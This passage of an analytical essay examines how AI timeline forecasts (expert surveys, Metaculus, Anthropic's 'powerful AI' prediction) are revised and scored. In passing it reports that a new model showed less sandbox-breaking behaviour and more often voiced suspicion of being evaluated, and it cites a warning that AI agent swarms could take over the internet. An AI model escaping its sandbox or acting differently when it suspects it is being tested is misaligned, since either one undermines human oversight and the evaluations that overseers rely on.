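This was a reasonable choice for anyone who expected a slowdown. But the experts also predicted that an 80% horizon of eight hours would first be reached in 2030, while even the seven-month trend would reach it in the second half of 2027. Justifying that date requires a reason to expect slower growth than in either trend.

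The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports two forecasts of when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10–15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* later reported that AI had probably done so on the institute's own benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions favour AI because they involve looking up large amounts of data, but an AI system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. If the result holds up, Cowen was much closer than Silver, though neither attached a probability to his range.

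The institute's summary suggested that the superforecasters had been "bullish" in their own predictions of this event. Good Judgment, the company that employs many of them, disputed this in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Both organisations have an interest in how the contest looks, so the published probabilities are a better record than either account.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. One group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs. Choosing these questions in advance makes it harder for either side to decide later that a surprising result was never relevant.

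### Why survey medians are weak evidence of updating

People who argue that experts have changed their minds about AI often cite the surveys by the research group AI Impacts. The surveys ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when it will be possible to automate every occupation. The dates below are when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

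| Survey | Answers analysed | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from the peer-reviewed report by Korzekwa and other members of the survey team. The others come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest survey. That article gives 2059 as the 2022 figure.

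If machines can do every task better than people, they can also do every job, so the forecast date for every job should be no later than the date for every task. In 2023 it was 69 years later, more than three times the 19 years by which the date for every task moved between 2016 and 2024. The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large.

Different people answered each survey. According to AI Impacts, the 2023 survey drew on authors from six publication venues, up from two in 2022. For the 2024 survey, the team invited people who had published at any of six venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

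The median's fall from 2060 to 2047 in the 14 months before October 2023 probably reflects some real updating. The questions were almost identical, the dates for tasks and occupations both moved earlier, and the survey team found that most groups replied at similar rates. ChatGPT was also released between the two surveys. But we can't tell from the medians how much of the 13-year shift came from researchers changing their minds and how much from a change in the sample.

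Portfolio describes the change since 2016 as a fall in the waiting time from 45 years to 18, but eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time.

The headline result also depends on how the answers are combined. Respondents give three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers, then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers give 95%, 45% and 25% chances of arrival by 2047. Averaging these gives 55%, so the combined curve would have passed 50% by then, even though two of the three researchers think a later date is more likely. Taking the median would give 45% instead.

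A single median also hides wide disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If a survey happens to attract more people from one side of a disagreement, its median can move by years.

Wording had large effects in the 2022 tournament too. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 74.8% chance that he would by 2100. In a survey just after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound change. They also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would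 do so before 2100. The chance for 2100 can't be smaller, because that period includes all the years before 2070.

Under an easier definition of AGI, 22.3% of 103 researchers surveyed in October 2026 said it had already arrived, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a trained person. Another 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which puts the median around 2030. The sample is small, but few of these researchers could have thought that AI already met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

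Surveying the same people again avoids the problem of a changing sample. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included people who had already answered in 2016. Its authors believed this was the first AI survey to return to earlier respondents.

### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

The forecasting site Metaculus appears to contradict the trend towards earlier dates seen in many other forecasts over the same period. Its median date for "weakly general AI" moved from April 2027 to August 2028. According to Hadshar, the median had also been 2028 in October 2022.

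Forecasters' beliefs have changed even though the median date has not. If they had kept assuming the same yearly chance since October 2022, the median would have moved to around 2032 by the summer of 2026. So they now think the event is more likely in any given year than they did in 2022, despite the later move.

The question's resolution criteria may explain why the date has not moved earlier. A single system must meet several specific requirements, including passing a formal Turing test and learning the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. AI companies have little commercial reason to arrange these tests, so a system could have the required abilities for years before anyone demonstrated all of them. Unchanged criteria can't by themselves explain a change in the date, but each year in which nobody runs the tests gives forecasters a reason to expect a longer delay, even while AI improves.

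If this explanation is right, dates for harder milestones with different criteria should have moved earlier, and they seem to have. In October 2022 Metaculus forecasters put a stronger form of general AI at 2040, twelve years after the weak form. By December 2025 the AI Futures Project was citing a combined forecast from Metaculus and another site, Manifold, that gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030, only about two years after the current date for the weak form. The comparison is rough because the combined forecast covers several questions and two groups of forecasters.

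The date could also have moved because different people were answering the Metaculus question, or because the April 2027 forecast was an overreaction. Metaculus could separate these explanations by asking the same forecasters both when a system will be able to meet the criteria and how long it will then take someone to prove it.

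## Applying the tests to AI forecasts that are still open

Nobody knows yet when general AI will arrive, so Metaculus can still add a better question about it. Most forecasts about AI taking over research or office work are also unresolved, so their questions can be improved as well. The numbered tests for judging a revision often can't be applied because records are missing, but forecasters can start keeping those records now.

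### A procedure in six steps

1. Archive every vintage with its code, data and parameter values, so that nobody has to rely on memory. This costs little money, but it keeps every mistake in public view. Companies that want to sell shares in the United States already leave such a trail with the regulator. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* compares successive drafts of Anthropic's filing and finds, for example, that a table of the company's contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments. Such a comparison shows what changed but not always why, since a change can come from the regulator's comments, from new events or from the managers' own choice.

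2. State the quantity, any condition attached to it, and whether the number is a mode, median or mean. If the front page of *AI 2027* had given both the most likely year and the medians, newspapers would have been less likely to confuse them. The price is that exact criteria can drift away from what people care about, as the video game in Metaculus's question may have done. Forecasting tournaments do this step routinely.

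3. List which observations would move the forecast, and in which direction. Otherwise a forecaster can treat almost any surprise as a reason for the revision they already wanted. Kokotajlo published such a list in December 2025. No list covers everything, so forecasters who use unlisted evidence should say that it was unlisted.

4. Once the real inputs are known, run the old model with them. This prevents a forecaster from blaming the inputs for a fault in the model. Someone has to keep old software working and measure the inputs, and measuring the efficiency of algorithms may take more work than the original forecast did. Hausfather and colleagues did an approximate version for climate projections. Crox did part of it for AI, though he changed the computing requirement too.

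5. Publish an attribution, including how far it depends on the order of the changes. This keeps forecasters from crediting evidence with a shift that came from their own judgement. Three changes require eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and five changes require 32. Economists do this for their nowcasts, and the AI Futures Project published an attribution for its rebuilt model.

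6. Let someone else grade the forecast, because forecasters who grade themselves can choose the scoring rule that suits them. The grader needs access, and may see evidence that it can't publish. AI companies already allow some outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested Anthropic's latest model before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Anthropic still decides for itself whether a model has crossed the thresholds in its safety policy. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes its decision that this one had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Testing is also getting harder, since the model voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models did.

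### A worked example: from 2032 to 2029

Suppose a research group forecasts when AI will be able to run a large software project alone. Its model has three inputs. The best system could complete one-hour tasks on 1 January 2026, the milestone requires a time horizon of 4,096 hours (about two years of full-time work), and the horizon doubles every six months. The group treats the result as its median:

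months from January 2026 = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Going from one hour to 4,096 takes twelve doublings, or 72 months, so the median is January 2032.

The group then makes three changes. It adds the best system of January 2026, which it had overlooked and which a new measurement shows could complete two-hour tasks. It corrects the release dates of several older systems, which gives a doubling time of four months. Finally, it lowers the required horizon to 1,024 hours, about six months of work, because recent systems seem more useful than their scores suggest. The milestone is now nine doublings away at four months each, which takes 36 months and puts the median in January 2029.

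| Change | Measurement, doubling time, threshold | Threshold, doubling time, measurement | Range over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New measurement | 6 months | 4 months | 4–6 months (11–17%) |
| Corrected doubling time | 22 months | 20 months | 18–24 months (50–67%) |
| Lowered threshold | 8 months | 12 months | 8–12 months (22–33%) |
| Total | 36 months | 36 months | 36 months |

The doubling time comes second in both orders shown, so its share looks more certain than it is. It accounts for 24 months if the group enters it first and 18 months if they enter it last.

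If the group leaves the threshold at 4,096 hours, the median moves only to September 2029. The measurement and the corrected dates therefore justify 28 months of the 36-month shift, and the other eight depend on a judgement about what the milestone requires.

The lower threshold belongs in the revision if the group originally asked when AI could run a large project alone, because the group has changed its mind about what that requires. If it asked when the time horizon would reach 4,096 hours, lowering the threshold changes the question, and the updated forecast for the original question is September 2029.

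The revised model also makes a prediction that someone can check soon. It implies a horizon of 16 hours in January 2027, whereas the old one implied four. A result near 16 would support the measurement and the doubling time but not the lower threshold, which has no effect on the predicted horizon. The group needs other evidence for the threshold, such as whether systems with horizons of a few weeks can run small projects alone.

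### Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic wrote in its recommendations for the US government's AI plan that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Eight months later, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to specify what would prove this forecast right or wrong. He wrote that he knew of no other AI company with an official forecast for AGI.

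Amodei had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt inferred that such a system should be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would
- do virtually all the scientific research and development that people can do remotely, at any one company in most relevant fields
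- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. The deadline is generous, since he takes "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year. The definition is his, not Anthropic's, though he invited corrections.

The probability was harder to establish. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but Anthropic's formal submission to the government said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The Amodei essay that Anthropic cited was weaker still, saying powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, and estimated 6% himself.

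With those figures, a hit would favour Anthropic by a factor of about eight (50% to 6%), but a miss would favour Greenblatt by a factor of less than two (94% to 50%). If Anthropic meant 25%, a miss would favour him by a factor of only 1.25. Anthropic's reputation as a forecaster could therefore gain a lot from the July deadline and can't lose much, and the vaguer its original probability was, the less it can lose. Greenblatt accepts that a single miss should not count for too much, but he thinks Anthropic would still need to admit it.

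### Markers on the way

A forecast with a deadline in 2027 should also have implications for 2026, but Greenblatt found no intermediate predictions from Anthropic except some by Amodei about how much code AI would write. He built a timeline himself by compressing the one in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length and working backwards from March 2027. The speed-ups below are for research engineers, and the tasks are those at an AI company that AI completes more than half the time.

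| Date | Speed-up of engineers | Length of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | – |
| March 2027 | powerful AI | – |

Greenblatt himself expected a speed-up of 1.75 times and tasks lasting nearly a day by the end of 2026, close to the table's figures for March.

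He also wrote that he would raise his 6% to perhaps 15% if AI matched the June marker. Readers can use such statements to check whether his numbers are consistent. Suppose he had given the June marker a 10% chance. Then only 1.5 of his six percentage points would come from futures in which AI reaches the marker, and the other 4.5 would come from futures in which AI is behind in June and then leaps ahead. That is consistent with his view that powerful AI by early 2027 would probably require a breakthrough.

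The evidence so far is mixed. Greenblatt extrapolated METR's trend to an 80% time horizon of three hours at the end of 2026, but METR had already measured slightly more than that in May. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September rated its newest model "well below" the company's researchers and engineers, whereas in the timeline above AI could by then do most of a junior research engineer's job.

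METR's November report on Anthropic is the hardest evidence to interpret. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. METR's figures imply that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic by about that much. Taken literally, this would put Anthropic ahead of the September marker and far beyond what Greenblatt expected. But his estimate was a rough guess, and AI may be helping with parts of research that the estimate leaves out. He had said that if progress fell between his forecast and the proposed timeline, he would move his dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

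### What Anthropic says now

Amodei has since used later dates. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted in his January essay that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reported the prediction in that essay as "could be two years away". In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that powerful AI was likely if AI's scaling laws, the steady gains from more computing power, continued "for only a year or two longer". That sentence, which appears to be the company's latest statement about when powerful AI might arrive, points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028 and doesn't mention the earlier prediction.

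Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a slightly different forecast in May. He gave a chance of more than 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Powerful AI in Greenblatt's sense could do that, so to be consistent, Clark can't think powerful AI is more likely than that by the same date. If his figure is near 60% and he still gave powerful AI a 50% chance by early 2027, its probability could rise by only about ten points over the following 20 months or so. He has probably become less confident about early 2027, although "more than 60%" could mean 80%.

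In November Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. It based this forecast on internal measurements and its expectations of the next models, and said that no current model had crossed the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, notes that sceptics will read such statements partly as promotion. Companies also have legal reasons to warn investors about things that may never happen. Nobody can score the forecast as stated, because "may soon" gives no date or probability.

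The possible outcomes of the March 2025 prediction are as follows.

| Outcome | What would count |
|---|---|
| Hit | By the start of July 2027, outside assessors find that AI can do all three kinds of work on Greenblatt's list |
| Miss | At the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't do any of them |
| Open revision | Before the deadline, Anthropic publishes a new date, says that it replaces the old one and explains the change |
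| Redefinition | Anthropic claims success for a weaker system, or adds a condition that the prediction did not have |

If a system can do only one or two kinds of work, graders should record a partial result, not a hit or a miss. The most likely kind is AI research, since companies will try to automate that first.

Amodei's June wording changes the date without withdrawing the old one, so it is not yet an open revision. It is also not a redefinition, unless someone later uses the condition about scaling laws to excuse the March 2025 prediction. If Anthropic argues after a miss that it only ever said "could", the vintage test will partly support that claim, because the formal submission and Amodei's essay both said "could". But Anthropic also published "we expect", which readers were entitled to believe.

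Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the new models with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These results resemble part of Amodei's description, which includes proving unsolved theorems. But it would be premature to declare his forecast a success on this basis, because being able to solve a hard problem doesn't necessarily mean being able to take over a laboratory's work.

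### When developers slow down

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it said it would pause training of its most capable models. That month Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI, saying "We must slow the pace" (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). Forecasts that assume AI development continues at full speed, as the AI Futures Project's have since August, may therefore never be scored. If the predicted AI doesn't arrive on time, the forecaster can say that development slowed, and nobody can show what would have happened at full speed.

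Taken literally, a condition such as "as fast as is technically feasible" fails at the first pause, even one of two weeks. A more useful condition would set a limit. For example, it might fail only if the leading developers together lose more than three months of training and also lose the position they held at the start. The forecaster could instead extend the deadline by the length of any pause. That works when one company is far ahead, but if another company carries on and takes the lead, the field may lose very little time.

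The condition can also be related to the outcome. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic wanted AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors. Developers would then slow down just when a forecast of early arrival was about to come true.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is on course to reach a milestone by 2028. If it is, developers see it coming and slow down four times out of five, which prevents it from arriving on time. If it isn't, they don't slow down. Developers therefore keep to full speed in 60% of cases (10% where AI is on course and 50% where it isn't), and AI reaches the milestone in only a sixth of those. A forecaster who gave a 50% chance "if nobody slows down", meaning the chance if something forced developers to carry on, would seem badly overconfident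 if scored only on the cases where they didn't slow down. Forecasters who attach a condition need to say whether they mean the chance in cases where developers happen not to slow down, or the chance if they were forced to carry on.

One partial remedy is to publish a conditional and an unconditional forecast together, along with the chance of a slowdown. For example, a forecaster might give the milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2028 at full speed and 20% with a slowdown, and put the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The unconditional forecast is then

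70% × 60% + 30% × 20% = 48%

If developers slow down and the milestone doesn't arrive, a grader can't score the 60% but can still score the other three numbers. A forecaster who had put the chance of a slowdown at 2% could not present the slowdown as bad luck unrelated to the forecast.

Intermediate indicators are another partial remedy, because a forecaster can score them before any slowdown. Greenblatt's markers for 2026 serve this purpose, as does the 16-hour horizon in the worked example. They don't test the forecast's last step, because a system could meet every marker and still lack some ability that full automation needs. Some indicators also depend on the companies that measure them. In its November filing, Anthropic admitted that it had at times noticed a large acceleration in its own research only after it had happened, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement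 threshold*.

Developers may also choose not to use an ability that their systems have. Anthropic told investors that it didn't expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering a rule to keep people in control of the process. If it adopts the rule, nobody will see Claude run all of the company's research, even if Claude could. Greenblatt's criterion still works because it concerns what AI can do, but a grader would have to test that ability directly, perhaps by having the system run a smaller research programme under supervision.

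A company that both builds AI and forecasts its progress has some control over the condition. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that its business plan relies on AI improving AI. If that is right, a long slowdown would require agreement among rivals or pressure from governments, and Anthropic's own forecasters have no special knowledge of how likely either is.

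### Two objections

Keeping strict records of forecasts may penalize the people who deserve the most credit. Greenblatt could examine Anthropic's prediction only because Anthropic made one, while companies that published no dates can't be checked in the same way. Forecasters who see this may start saying only that something "could" happen. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that might take over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Because he gave no probability, he will not have been wrong if this doesn't happen.

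Graders can reduce this danger by choosing what to reward. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Greenblatt's 6% will score less than 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.88 if it does. If graders treat an unexplained "could" as 50%, a vague forecaster avoids the worst scores but can never earn a good one. This is somewhat unfair to a forecaster who meant 20%, but that forecaster can avoid the problem by stating the number.

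Readers can also stop treating every revision as an embarrassment. Greenblatt gives Anthropic some credit for making any prediction at all, and says he would keep more respect for forecasters who made intermediate predictions and admitted when these failed. An organisation that publishes a wrong date and openly corrects it has told the public more than one that never named a date. Organisations will still have an incentive to stay silent, especially companies that are selling shares.

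The second objection is that judgement can't be fully written down. Experienced forecasters notice things they can't put into a forecasting model, and a rule that admitted only listed evidence would make them ignore some of what they know. Kokotajlo could hardly have listed in advance how impressive a new AI model would seem to him. Greenblatt's 6% includes an allowance for the views of people who expect AI sooner, such as Amodei, and he didn't use a formula to set that allowance.

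But forecasters can record a judgement without explaining it. The group in the worked example can't prove that 1,024 hours is enough, but it can report that this judgement moved its median by eight to twelve months. Lifland did something similar when he published his own later date beside the one from his model. After enough forecasts, a grader can compare the adjusted forecasts with the model's and see whether the adjustments improved them, even if the forecaster could never explain the adjustments. AGI may provide only one outcome to compare, so graders will have to rely mostly on shorter-term forecasts, and skill at those may not carry over to AGI.
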